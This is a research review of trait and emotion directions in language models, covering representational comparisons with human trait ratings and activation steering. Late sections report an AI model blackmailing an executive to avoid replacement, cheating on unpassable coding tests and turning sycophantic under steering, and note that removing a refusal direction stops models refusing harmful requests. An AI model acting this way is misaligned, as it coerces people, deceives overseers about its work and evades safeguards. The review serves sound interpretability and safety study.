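A direction for warmth can be stable and separate its own examples well, yet have little to do with warmth as people understand it. Comparing many directions at once is a harder test, because psychologists know a good deal about which traits go together. People who see someone as warm usually also see them as kind and seldom as cruel, but can infer much less about whether they are precise. If a model's directions represent the same traits, the similarities between them should follow the same pattern. Sixteen directions give 120 pairwise similarities, and directions that actually track formality or length are unlikely to reproduce the human pattern across all of them.

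### The Mantel correlation

The comparison needs two tables that cover the same traits. One contains the correlations between people's ratings on each pair of traits, and the other usually contains the cosine similarities between the model's trait directions. Both tables are symmetric, so only the entries on one side of the diagonal count. The Mantel correlation is the ordinary correlation between those entries:

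*r*_M = corr(*H*_ij, *M*_ij) over all pairs with *i* < *j*

where *H*_ij is the human correlation between traits *i* and *j*, and *M*_ij is the similarity between the model's directions for them. Here is an invented example with three traits.

| Pair of traits | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Agreeableness and neuroticism | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Conscientiousness and neuroticism | −0.3 | 0.0 |

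The human entries average 0 and the model's average 0.3. Subtracting these averages leaves (0.5, −0.2, −0.3) and (0.3, 0, −0.3). Multiplying the entries pair by pair and adding the products gives 0.24. Dividing that by the product of the two lengths, 0.616 × 0.424, gives a Mantel correlation of 0.92.

The correlation is high even though the model's directions for agreeableness and neuroticism point partly the same way, while in people the two traits are negatively related. This is possible because the Mantel correlation ignores each table's average level and spread, and measures only whether the pairs that are relatively similar in one table are relatively similar in the other. It therefore helps to report the slope as well, which is the average change in the model's entries for each one-unit increase in the human entries. Here the slope is 0.24/0.38, or 0.63, so differences between pairs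 tend to be smaller in the model's table than in the human one. A slope above 1 would mean they tend to be larger.

Ordinary significance tests don't work on these entries, because each trait appears in several pairs. Researchers instead shuffle the trait labels in one table many times and check how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one. Three traits have only six orderings, which give correlations of 0.92, 0.80, 0.11, −0.11, −0.80 and −0.92 in the example. The true ordering gives the highest correlation, but this would happen by chance one time in six. Sixteen traits have about 21 trillion orderings, so researchers sample some, typically 10,000. The test is fairly easy to pass, because the result will be highly significant even if both tables do little more than separate good traits from bad ones. The same test can be used to compare the tables of two models,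 as in research on emotions.

### Ratings of fictional characters

The largest comparison so far, *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026), uses 77.4 million ratings from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers placed fictional characters on scales such as cowardly–brave. The researchers dropped scales about attributes such as age, looks and occupation, along with scales on which too few characters scored clearly high or low. This left 414 scales and 2,000 characters. They then correlated each pair of scales across the characters to make a table of how traits go together in the human ratings. Two tables built from random halves of the raters agreed at 0.998, so noise in the ratings can't explain much of any mismatch with a model.

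Geng and colleagues built the model's table by adapting the persona vectors pipeline to Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. For each scale, another model wrote ten scenarios in which people at the two ends would act differently. Qwen then responded in the role of the five characters that people had rated highest on the scale and the five they had rated lowest, with prompts such as "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning". After filtering the responses with a judge model, the researchers had enough left to compute a direction for 385 scales. They computed the directions at layer 20, which gave the highest agreement of the layers they tried, though earlier work on the same model had also chosen it.

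The Mantel correlation over the 73,920 pairs was 0.77. Some of these pairs are near-synonyms, which any model competent in English would place together, so Geng and colleagues grouped scales with an absolute correlation above 0.8 in the human data and left out all pairs within a group. This lowered the correlation only to 0.71. They also compared the tables one row at a time, which shows whether a single trait has the same relations to all the others. The median correlation across rows was 0.80. Empath–psychopath had the highest, at 0.92, and the lowest-scoring scales included Coke–Pepsi and activist–nonpartisan, which hardly apply to most characters.

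Two axes account for 59% of the variation among the 385 directions. The larger (37%) covers scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant, precise–vague and diligent–lazy, and the other (22%) covers warm–cold, kind–cruel and joyful–miserable. Rosenberg and colleagues found almost the same pair in 1968 when they analysed people's judgements of which trait words belong together. Psychologists now call the two axes competence and warmth, or the Big Two. The match is notable because neither axis was given to the model.

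The 0.77 could partly reflect agreement about which end of each scale people admire. Some of the quiz's scales run from bad to good and others from good to bad, so a model that encoded only which end is admired would get the sign right for many pairs of scales and produce a respectable Mantel correlation. Geng and colleagues still obtained 0.61 after removing the competence axis from every direction. But this check leaves in place the warmth axis, along which lie the scales that most plainly contrast pleasant with unpleasant, such as positive–negative and sunny–gloomy. Removing both axes would show how much agreement there is about anything finer.

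### What the character names contribute

Some agreement with the human table is built into the prompts, because Geng and colleagues chose the characters from the same ratings that make up that table. If people rate the same characters as both warm and kind, the prompts for both scales use those characters, and the two directions come out similar partly because the model played the same roles. The final directions use 877 different characters to fill 3,850 places, so the average character served more than four scales.

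Geng and colleagues tested how much the names matter by repeating the extraction with prompts that named only the trait or only the character. Every kind of prompt gave a usable direction for 220 traits.

| What the prompt names | Usable scales, of 402 | Mantel correlation on the 220 shared traits |
|---|---|---|
| Trait only | 255 | 0.635 |
| Character only | 310 | 0.707 |
| Character and trait | 385 | 0.775 |

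Without names, the variance that the two tables share falls from about 60% to about 40%. This drop casts doubt on the size of the headline result but not on the basic finding, because the choice of characters cannot explain the correlation of 0.635 that remains. Prompts with only a character also did better than prompts with only the trait word. The scenarios still concerned the trait, but the characters evidently contributed much of the human structure.

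The drop is hard to interpret because the character names also affect how well Qwen acts out a trait. When the prompt contained only a trait word, Qwen often failed to act out the unattractive end. It produced too few clear responses on 18 of 54 scales with a morally harmful end, but always produced enough when the prompt gave both a character and a trait. So the directions from trait words alone may agree less with people because the responses behind them are tamer. The 220 shared traits are also limited to those that Qwen displayed without a role, and the figure for all 385 could differ. One way to separate the explanations would be to give each trait characters that no other trait uses. The quiz has enough characters to do this for about 200 traits.

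Geng and colleagues also tested the directions on new text. They collected lines of dialogue by 256 characters not used in the extraction, averaged Qwen's activations over each character's lines, and correlated the result with each of the 385 directions. This gave every character a personality profile, which they compared with the human ratings. The median correlation was 0.33 over all traits, and 0.40 over the 195 traits whose rows had matched best. For Michael Corleone of *The Godfather* it was 0.77 on those 195. The correlation could be negative when a character's speech was misleading. Little John's was −0.51 because his blunt lines made him look cold and self-interested, while people see him as a warm companion.

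The dialogue contains almost no trait words, so the directions respond to more than personality vocabulary. But the significance test shuffled the traits, not the characters, so it can't show that a character's lines match that character's own ratings better than another character's. If most characters in popular fiction have similar profiles and most dialogue projects onto the directions similarly, nearly every correlation will be positive even if the directions don't distinguish between characters. Qwen may also have memorised famous lines and who spoke them. Comparing each character's lines with other characters' ratings would test whether the match is specific to the character, and using newly written dialogue would test whether it depends on memorisation.

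### Exaggerated correlations in questionnaire answers

The quiz records how people see others, while questionnaires record how people describe themselves, so the relations among traits may differ between the two. For example, a person who seems warm may also seem honest because observers like them, without being any more honest than others.

*From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can reproduce the correlations among people's self-reported traits. For each of 816 Chinese participants, the researchers gave the model that person's 20 Big Five answers and asked it to answer as that person on nine other questionnaires, which covered subjects such as stress, resilience and self-compassion. The correlations among scales in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers followed the human ones closely, with an *R*² of 0.92, compared with 0.52 for a baseline that used only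 the similarity in meaning between questions. But the slope of the model's correlations against the human ones was 1.42, so a human correlation of 0.30 became roughly 0.43. All 12 model versions exaggerated the human correlations.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the human answers. People misread items and lose concentration, which weakens the correlations between their scores:

*r*_observed = *r*_true × √(α₁α₂)

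where α₁ and α₂ are the reliabilities of the two scales. The human scales had an average reliability of 0.75, so the true correlations should be about a third higher than the observed ones. When Liu and colleagues corrected the human table for this, the models' slopes fell to around 1.0. They conclude that a model acts as an idealised participant who answers without noise.

A more mundane explanation also fits their results, which is that any method that predicts many scales from a few answers tends to exaggerate the correlations between those scales. Suppose two scales each correlate 0.6 with neuroticism and have nothing else in common. In people, they will correlate 0.36 with each other. But predictions of both scales from neuroticism alone will correlate perfectly, because they leave out everything that distinguishes the scales. Liu and colleagues found the same exaggeration in an ordinary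 linear regression, which doesn't represent an ideal participant. Its slope was as high as 1.55 and fell to 1.12 as they added more noise to its predictions.

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) question the noise account on different grounds in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*. They used data from 272 Taiwanese university students who completed seven questionnaires in Traditional Chinese, with 16 subscales in total, on empathy, mood, peace of mind, the Big Five, views of the self, life satisfaction and loneliness. Each model predicted a student's answers to the other questionnaires from their answers to one, and each questionnaire was used in turn as the input. The 14 models were base and instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest models understated the human correlations, with slopes of just over 0.5, while Qwen 14B Instruct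 exaggerated them, with a slope of 1.53.

After correcting the human table for noise, Hsu and colleagues still found slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 in models with at least 7 billion parameters. But this analysis uses one score per questionnaire, which leaves only 21 correlations. With all 16 subscales, the corrected slopes were 0.62 to 0.92, so the exaggeration disappeared. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the Big Five subscales, which have two items each and such low reliabilities that the formula overcorrects. Using only the five most reliable subscales raises the slopes above 1.2 again, but with the nine subscales that have acceptable reliability (at least 0.70), the average slope is 0.94. These data don't show whether models exaggerate beyond what noise in the human answers would explain.

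### From answers to activations

Hsu and colleagues then looked for the same structure inside the models. To extract a direction for a subscale such as loneliness, they gave the model a set of answers to all 114 questionnaire items. The loneliness items had either the highest or the lowest possible scores, and the other answers were random. The model then answered 20 open questions in character, such as how it spends a weekend, and the mean difference between the high and low conditions gave the direction. They repeated this with ten sets of random background answers. Because these answers are random, the prompts contain no information about which traits go together in people, which makes the design cleaner than one that uses characters chosen from human ratings.

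They also gave the model a student's answers to one questionnaire and an item from another, and trained probes to predict the student's real answer to that item from the model's activation. Each probe was a ridge regression, which is a linear regression that keeps its weights small. The predicted answers yield another table of correlations to compare with the human one. The table below shows five of the models. Its last column gives the slope in the models' own answers.

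| Model | Directions: Mantel correlation | Probe: Mantel correlation | Slope in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B Instruct | 0.66 | 0.84 | 1.53 |
| Qwen 14B base | 0.13 | 0.82 | 1.28 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.37 | 0.83 | 1.35 |
| Llama 8B base | −0.06 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 0.5B Instruct | near 0 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The directions matched the human structure only in the larger instruct models, and no base model exceeded 0.14. The highest figure, 0.66 for Qwen 14B Instruct, is somewhat inflated because Hsu and colleagues picked the layer with the strongest match. At a fixed depth of 60%, it falls to 0.51, while Qwen 7B Instruct falls from 0.42 to 0.29 and Llama 8B Instruct stays at 0.37. Qwen 14B Instruct also showed a clear match when Hsu and colleagues removed the questionnaires' names from the prompt or used the model's chat format.

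Base models probably do encode which traits go together, since they were pretrained on the same text as the instruct models. Their scores are more likely low because they drift out of character, so that the activations have little to do with the subscale. In the smaller models, the directions were also unreliable from one extraction to another, which pushes any Mantel correlation towards zero. Recording activations on the same fixed texts for base and instruct models would test whether drift explains the low scores.

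The probe's results are not strong evidence that base models contain the structure, because the regression learns from the students' real answers. If an activation preserved only the answers that the model had just read, the regression could still learn that lonely students tend to be less satisfied with life, and the predicted table would resemble the human one. This would explain why the probe reaches 0.73 even in Qwen 0.5B Instruct, whose directions show no such structure. The probe would have to outperform the same regression applied directly to the questionnaire answers before one could credit the model with any inference. Hsu and colleagues did show that the link between student and activation matters, since shuffling the activations between students reduced the slope for Llama 8B Instruct from 1.70 to 0.25.

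The probe's tables also exaggerate the human correlations, with slopes of 1.38 to 1.77 in nine models. The probe itself produces much of this exaggeration, so the slopes alone don't show that it is present inside small models whose answers lack it. Hsu and colleagues tested this with synthetic data. They generated 272 artificial students whose 16 scores followed the human correlations, converted the scores into artificial activations with a random matrix, added noise, and ran the same regression. The true slope was 1 by construction. The recovered slope was about 1.05 with little noise and about 1.5 with a lot, although the pattern of correlations remained nearly perfect.

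To account for noise, the researchers matched each real model to a noise level in the synthetic data and subtracted the slope found at that level. The remaining slopes ranged from −0.09 in Qwen 3B Instruct to 0.66 in Qwen 14B Instruct. These numbers are rough because they had to estimate the noise from the reliability of the trait directions, which come from a different procedure. The synthetic test is worth copying in any study that compares the size of correlations recovered by a probe, and it doesn't require a language model.

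Across the 14 models, those whose directions best matched the human structure also tended to exaggerate the human correlations more in their answers (*r* = 0.68). Hsu and colleagues don't claim a causal path from the directions to the answers. The models come from only two families, so they are hardly 14 independent cases, and larger instruct models could have both properties for unrelated reasons. Qwen 14B base is also an exception. Its answers exaggerate the human correlations, with a slope of 1.28, but its directions barely match them, so its answers don't seem to depend on the geometry that this method detects. Hsu and colleagues tried some steering, but changing an answer by steering along a direction wouldn't show that the model normally uses that direction to infer one questionnaire from another.

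### A theory of people, or word associations?

A match between the two tables could mean that the model has learned how people see one another. Psychologists call a person's beliefs about which traits go together an implicit personality theory, and these beliefs shape people's impressions even when they have little information. In *Conceptual trait associations predict impressions of highly variable faces*, Illithova, Young and colleagues (2025) asked 147 people in Britain questions such as how likely a friendly person is to be nice. The answers predicted which traits went together when other British participants judged photographs of strangers, and the same held for Chinese participants. Since faces are a poor guide to personality, part of this structure must come from the people judging them.

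People's beliefs about how traits go together also carry over from one kind of judgement to another. *Understanding trait impressions from faces* reports correlations of at least 0.74 between tables of trait relations drawn from people's beliefs, their impressions of faces, their views of people they know and their stereotypes of groups. But *Facial Impressions Are Predicted by the Structure of Group Stereotypes* reports that the relations among traits in facial impressions differ by the race and gender of the person judged, in ways that follow stereotypes about the group. A model could therefore match human impressions very well while reproducing people's mistakes about one another. This applies directly to the quiz, where the targets are fictional and have only the personality that writers and audiences give them.

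Self-reports come closer to how traits vary among real people, though habits of answering and the wording of items affect them too. A model that matches them may have learned how people answer questionnaires, which is again knowledge about people. If so, that knowledge isn't always consistent. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave three open models real people's answers to one questionnaire and had the models complete another. Over 139 pairings, the simulated correlations correlated with the human ones at 0.70 to 0.73, mostly because they had the right sign. A consistent view of how two traits relate should give similar results whichever trait is predicted from the other. But empathy and conscientiousness correlated 0.63 when Qwen 3.8 27B predicted conscientiousness from empathy, and −0.41 when it predicted empathy from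 conscientiousness. Each figure comes from only 40 simulated people, but chance can hardly explain a gap that wide.

The main rival explanation is that models pick up the structure from word associations in text. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, provide the best evidence for it. They used only the fixed list of numbers that a model looks up for each token before its first layer, so the model never processed a sentence. They built a direction for each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, from ten pairs of opposites per scale, and placed 301 words along these directions. The correlations among the scales in Gemma 3 12B matched those in ratings by 1,750 Americans at 0.82. The similarities between the directions matched the human correlations at 0.76, almost exactly the figure that Geng and colleagues obtained from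 acted-out scenarios. The main dimension in both the human ratings and the model was good versus bad. The ratings were of words such as "winter" rather than of people, so the result isn't strictly comparable with Geng and colleagues', but it shows how closely a model can match the structure of human ratings without representing anyone's behaviour.

This kind of comparison predates current chatbots. In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022), Cutler and Condon derived correlations among trait words from an earlier language model and compared them with survey ratings. Only 3% of the significant correlations in the survey had the opposite sign in the model. For the 385 quiz scales, the obvious next step is to build a correlation table from the embeddings of the words at the two ends of each scale, then test how much the directions from acted-out scenarios add.

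Hsu and colleagues did run a control of this kind. They measured how similar the questionnaire items were in wording, using each model's own looked-up numbers and then a separate text-embedding model, and calculated the correlation between the human table *H* and the model's table *M* with the wording table *S* held constant:

*r*_HM·S = (*r*_HM − *r*_HS *r*_MS) / √((1 − *r*_HS²)(1 − *r*_MS²))

No model's match fell by as much as 0.03, so the 0.66 for Qwen 14B Instruct hardly changed. The average over the 14 models went from 0.115 to 0.113, but this is uninformative because most of the models had almost no match to begin with.

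But the control depends on how well it measures wording, and other research suggests that wording can predict far more. *semanticfa* (2026), which introduces software for analysing questionnaires from their text alone, describes a study in which Hommel and Arslan trained a model to predict correlations from item wording. For whole scales, its predictions correlated 0.84 with the real values after adjustment for sampling error. Suppose a wording table correlated 0.84 with the human table and 0.55 with the model's. By the formula above, a match of 0.66 would fall to 0.44. General-purpose embeddings are a weaker control, partly because they often place opposites such as "I feel lonely" and "I never feel lonely" close together. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their control doesn't rule out broader associations learned from text.

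Familiarity with the data could also help a model. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, had three recent models fill in missing answers in two surveys, and compared them with a simple rule that picks the answer closest in meaning to one the person has already given. The models always beat the rule on a survey whose data are public. On an unpublished survey, they did no better than the rule when only a fifth of each person's answers were known. The surveys also differed in topic, so this doesn't prove that the models had seen the public one. The character ratings are public too, so a comparison with unpublished ratings of new characters would be more convincing.

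A model's trait structure could reflect both word associations and a theory of people, since people express their theories in words and a model could learn the theory from the associations. Word associations alone are probably enough to produce the broad division into warmth and competence. Evidence for a theory of people would have to come from cases where the two would give different results, such as traits that writers often mention together but that readers don't infer from each other.

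Much less evidence supports the idea that the tables describe the model's own dispositions. One study extracted Qwen's directions from its role-play of characters and the other from its imitations of randomly completed questionnaires, so neither used the model's ordinary replies. Even when models rate themselves, the structure of their ratings doesn't simply follow their internal structure. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared correlations between models' numerical self-ratings with correlations between matching internal probes. In four of six pairs of concepts, the probe correlations couldn't account for the self-rating correlations, which were stronger or had the opposite sign. To find a structure in models' own dispositions, researchers would have to measure several traits in the everyday behaviour of many models and see, for instance, whether models that check their figures are also considerate.

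## Testing whether the direction changes behaviour

The methods described so far only read activations, whereas steering changes them while the model generates text. If a direction for conscientiousness affects how a model behaves, shifting the activations along it should make the replies more careful.

### The steering test

At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces each activation *h* with

*h* + α*v*

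where *v* is the trait direction and α is the strength. A negative α pushes towards the low end of the trait. Researchers usually do this at every token the model generates. Blas and colleagues found that steering every token worked better than steering every second, third or fourth one.

Strength is the hardest setting to choose, because a push that is too weak does nothing and one that is too strong produces gibberish. A figure like α = 10 means little on its own, since activations vary in length between models and layers. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore express strength as a fraction of the average activation's length. Blas and colleagues use half the distance between the two group means as their unit, so one unit moves an activation from the midpoint to the high mean. In the earlier three-number example of a trait score, one unit is 1.414. The new text's activation, (3, 4, 1), has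 a length of 5.10, so one unit is 28% of its length.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* explains that adding a vector to an activation changes both its angle and its length. Suppose the added vector is perpendicular to the activation. At a strength of 0.05, meaning the vector is 0.05 times as long as the activation, the activation turns by about 3 degrees and its length hardly changes. At a strength of 0.5, it turns by 27 degrees and becomes 12% longer. These very different interventions both appear in the emotion study described below.

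To find the limit, researchers raise α step by step and stop when the text deteriorates. Blas and colleagues scored each reply with a classifier trained to recognise acceptable sentences. They stopped when the average score fell below 95% of its value without steering, or when more than 5% of replies scored below 90% of that value. This test catches broken grammar but not nonsense. They showcase an essay on *Finding Nemo* written under three successive injections. In it, Nemo's father, Marlin, is rescued by "a fish who is a diver" and is later called Martin. A separate check on facts or task performance would catch such errors.

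The test also needs a control. A random direction of equal length shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. It is best to try several and see whether the trait direction's effect stands out. But random directions are a weak control. Stricter ones are the direction for an unrelated trait, or a direction computed from the same texts after shuffling the high and low labels.

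The other natural comparison is a prompt that asks for the trait, since most people would try that first. The researcher should also score traits other than the target. If steering towards conscientiousness raises agreeableness just as much, the direction may just make the model nicer. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five steering methods on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that side effects on other behaviours depended on the combination of method, model and target, so side effects measured for one combination do not reliably predict those for another.

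### Steering against prompting in 14 models

Blas and colleagues compared steering with prompting in 14 instruct models of 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Olmo and Qwen families. They measured the Big Five with a version of the IPIP-NEO-120 questionnaire, which the models answered with single letters, and with open questions about situations, which GPT-5.1 wrote from the questionnaire items. Replies to the open questions began with "I would" and were at most 64 tokens long.

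For each trait, the researchers tried every layer and raised the strength one unit at a time until the replies failed the fluency check. During this search, small classifiers scored the replies. They were trained on the same statements used to produce the directions, so a reply could score highly merely for resembling those statements. For the final comparison, GPT-5.1 scored the replies to the open questions instead.

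The prompting method was Personality Prompting, an established baseline for the Big Five. Each method's overall score was the average over the five traits of

(score when steered up) + 6 − (score when steered down)

on a scale from 1 to 5 for each trait. A perfect method gets 10. A method that does nothing gets 6, because the two trait scores cancel. The table shows six of the models, with the points above 6 in brackets.

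| Model | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 8.5 (2.5) | 7.3 (1.3) |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.3 (3.3) | 8.5 (2.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 (3.1) | 8.7 (2.7) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.7 (2.7) | 8.3 (2.3) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.9 (1.9) | 8.7 (2.7) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.5 (1.5) | 9.0 (3.0) |

Steering with mean differences beat prompting in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6 to 16.4%. These percentages understate the gap because the scores include 6 points that any method receives automatically. On Olmo 3.1 32B, steering had nearly twice the effect of prompting. All three exceptions were Gemma models. Prompting did better on the 4B and 27B versions, and on the 1B version the search found only one setting that worked. In 13 of the 14 models, combining the prompt and the vector beat prompting alone by 5.6 to 21.9% and steering alone by 3.3 to 26.7%.

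This result contradicts a 2025 study by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the new study. They used very similar directions and found that prompting worked better, as Wu and colleagues had found for more concrete concepts in AxBench. Blas and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how earlier studies searched for the best steering strength. Those studies typically tried a few strengths in arbitrary units, so they would miss the best setting if it was thousands of units away.

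The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because Blas and colleagues also changed which tokens they steered and did not rerun their own method with the old, narrow range of strengths. The comparison also favours steering. They searched for the best layer and strength for each trait and model, apparently using the same situations on which they then compared the methods, but did not tune the prompt in this way. The result therefore shows that carefully tuned steering can beat a standard prompt on short replies, but not that it would beat a prompt improved with equal effort. In the study of occupational roles, prompting still did at least as well as steering.

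Within the tested range, the effect of steering was nearly proportional to its strength. In 89% of cases, a straight line explained at least 85% of the variance in the target trait. A researcher can therefore aim for a moderate increase in a trait and expect to get one.

### Perfect probes that barely steer

The same study gives a reason for caution about choosing a direction by its accuracy. Classifiers trained on the activations at a supplied "Yes" or "No" separated the two poles of every construct perfectly, because they could detect the answer word. Blas and colleagues made five kinds of steering vector from these activations, four using classifiers and one using a mean difference. They made a sixth from the mean difference between activations on the statements themselves, where classifiers almost never separated the poles perfectly.

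On the open questions, the vector from the statements had the strongest effect in 89.5% of comparisons, while none of the other five exceeded 2.1%. Blas and colleagues give two reasons: mean differences point more directly at the group means than classifiers do, and statements carry fuller meaning than a "Yes" or "No". Their figures support only the second reason, because the mean difference from the "Yes" and "No" activations had the strongest effect in just 1.2% of comparisons, no better than the best classifiers on the same activations.

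Steering Qwen3 1.7B towards conscientiousness with the mean difference from the answer words raised its questionnaire score by 0.8 points, almost as much as the 1.0 from the statements. On the open questions, the answer-word direction produced a gain of 0.3, compared with 1.3 for the statement direction. A questionnaire alone would have hidden much of this gap, so a researcher who steers with a direction taken from questionnaire answers should test it on something other than a questionnaire.

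### Why the traits moved together differently than in people

Blas and colleagues also checked how steering one trait affected the other four. In people, agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to go together, a cluster called stability. Extraversion and openness form a second cluster, called plasticity. Blas and colleagues call these clusters the Big Two, a name other psychologists use for warmth and competence. The table shows how many of 13 models had the expected relation between each pair of traits.

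| Pair | Expected relation | Models that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Positive | 10 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Negative | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | Positive | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Negative | 1 |

No model showed all four, and Blas and colleagues suggest there may be a gap between what models learn and human psychology. But their criterion was strict. They steered each trait in a pair up and down, and all four resulting correlations had to have the right sign. Random signs would pass one time in 16, whereas the models passed in 46% of cases. The models therefore partly matched the human pattern, with one conspicuous failure.

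The failure could occur even if the model has learned the human correlation. People who are more anxious than others tend to be less organised, but that doesn't mean making someone more anxious would make them less organised, and steering tests something closer to this second claim. A model steered towards neuroticism might answer a question about a deadline by describing worrying and checking everything twice, which a scorer could easily read as conscientious. Reading the replies would show whether this happened.

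The study's measure of leakage, meaning how much other traits move with the target, is hard to interpret. It is the average correlation between traits as the strength rises, which was 0.4 in Qwen3 8B and 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B. A correlation measures how steadily a second trait moves with the target, not how far, so a rise from 3.0 to 3.1 can correlate with the target as strongly as a rise from 3.0 to 5.0. Blas and colleagues also kept only trends for which a straight line explained at least 75% of the variance, and any two such trends must have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Reporting how many points each trait changed would be simpler and more informative.

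### When the probe moves more than the output

A trait score taken from activations is a poor measure of whether steering worked. If *v* has a length of 1, then

(*h* + α*v*) · *v* = *h* · *v* + α

so the score at that layer rises by exactly α, whatever the direction represents. Only the model's output can show an effect on behaviour.

In Harada and Hamada's main experiment, Llama 3 8B read a questionnaire statement and named the Big Five trait it concerned. The researchers set the 30% of neurons most selective for a target trait to the 99th percentile of their usual values, and set the neurons for the statement's true trait to the 1st percentile. This switched a probe's output far more reliably than the model's own label.

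Raising the activation of the target trait's neurons was enough to shift the probe's predictions towards that trait, with little effect on other traits. Lowering the activation of the true trait's neurons mostly scattered the predictions across the wrong traits. The probe predicted the target about a quarter as often as the three other wrong traits combined, while picking among the four wrong traits at random would have given a third. So the suppression removed evidence for the true trait without adding any for the target.

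The label was much harder to control than the probe's output. Changing neurons in a single layer was enough to change the probe's output but had almost no effect on the label. When neurons were changed throughout the model, extraversion was the easiest trait to produce. Attempts to produce agreeableness or neuroticism often produced extraversion too, and conscientiousness and openness hardly changed. Harada and Hamada note that the neurons for extraversion overlapped more with those for other traits, which may explain why it appeared when other traits were targeted. It is also possible that this model tends to answer "extraversion" whenever something disrupts it. Setting an equal number of random neurons to extreme values would distinguish these explanations.

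The experiment probably understates what steering can do, because Harada and Hamada intervened only at the first generated token, and later computation could offset the change. It also concerns recognising a trait rather than acting on it. Even so, it shows how much researchers could overstate their findings by reporting only the probe results.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The strongest evidence that a psychological direction can change consequential behaviour comes from research on emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. In each story, a character feels the emotion, but the text never uses the word or a direct synonym. They averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally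 neutral dialogues.

Their first test measured the model's preferences. The model repeatedly chose between two activities from a set of 64, and the researchers used its choices to calculate an Elo rating for each activity, as in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more tended to have lower ones (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model only on the tokens describing half of the activities, leaving the other half as a comparison. Adding "blissful" at a strength of 0.5 raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 means the model would choose an activity 77% of the time over one that previously had the same rating.

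Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's activation and the ratings predicted the effect of steering with that emotion (*r* = 0.85). This agreement between the correlations and the steering effects is better evidence than either alone. However, steering on the words that describe an activity could change how the model interprets the activity rather than its preference for it.

The second test used much weaker steering in a scenario designed to elicit blackmail. The model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced, and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. The table shows how often it blackmailed him.

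| Vector | Subtracted (−0.05) | No steering | Added (+0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

The increases in blackmail are more informative than the decreases. Blackmail takes several steps of planning, so almost any disturbance to the model might make it rarer, and adding either "happy" or "sad" did so. A disturbance alone seems less likely to make it three times as common. Comparing the emotions with random directions would have measured the effect of disturbance more directly, but the main results only compare emotions with one another.

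Counting only blackmail can make a model's behaviour seem to improve when it has not. As the researchers added more of the anger direction, the model blackmailed more often up to a strength of about 0.025, then less often. At 0.1, it told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to use for blackmail.

Sofroniew and colleagues found similar effects in seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. When they raised the steering strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1, the model's cheating rate rose from about 5% to 70% of attempts. In one task, the steered model cheated without any visible sign of desperation in its text. So the vector can change what the model does without changing its tone, which most studies of personality steering have not shown.

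Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" direction also made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting it made the model harsher. Calm steering reduced blackmail and cheating, but the added sycophancy made the model somewhat less honest with the user.

These results may not apply to the released version of Sonnet 4.5. That version identified the blackmail scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone, so the researchers used an earlier snapshot. Outsiders can't repeat the steering on the same model because its weights are closed.

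Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning emotion-like behaviour partly caused by representations of emotion concepts. They don't claim that it feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even the functional claim has only partial support. In animals, an emotion reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues show changes in output. Human emotions also lack the uniform neural signatures that one vector per emotion might suggest. The steering results don't depend on this dispute, because they concern the effects of a representation, whatever it is called.

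### What a steering effect proves

A steering effect with good controls shows that adding a particular vector at a particular strength is enough to change a behaviour. But the model might never use that direction in the same way without steering. In the search on Qwen3 1.7B, the best setting for raising conscientiousness on the open questions was nine units, which is nine times the distance from the midpoint to the average conscientious statement. Ordinary prompts may never produce such activations.

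A better test of whether the model uses the direction is to remove it, replacing *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

which sets the score to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged. If a model that normally checks its figures stops doing so, the direction probably contributes to its checking. Arditi and colleagues did this in 2024 for refusal, and found that removing one direction was enough to stop models refusing harmful requests. Natural variation can help too. Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each without steering, and the versions that activated "desperate" more tended to produce more blackmail. Six versions are few, but the pattern agrees with the steering.

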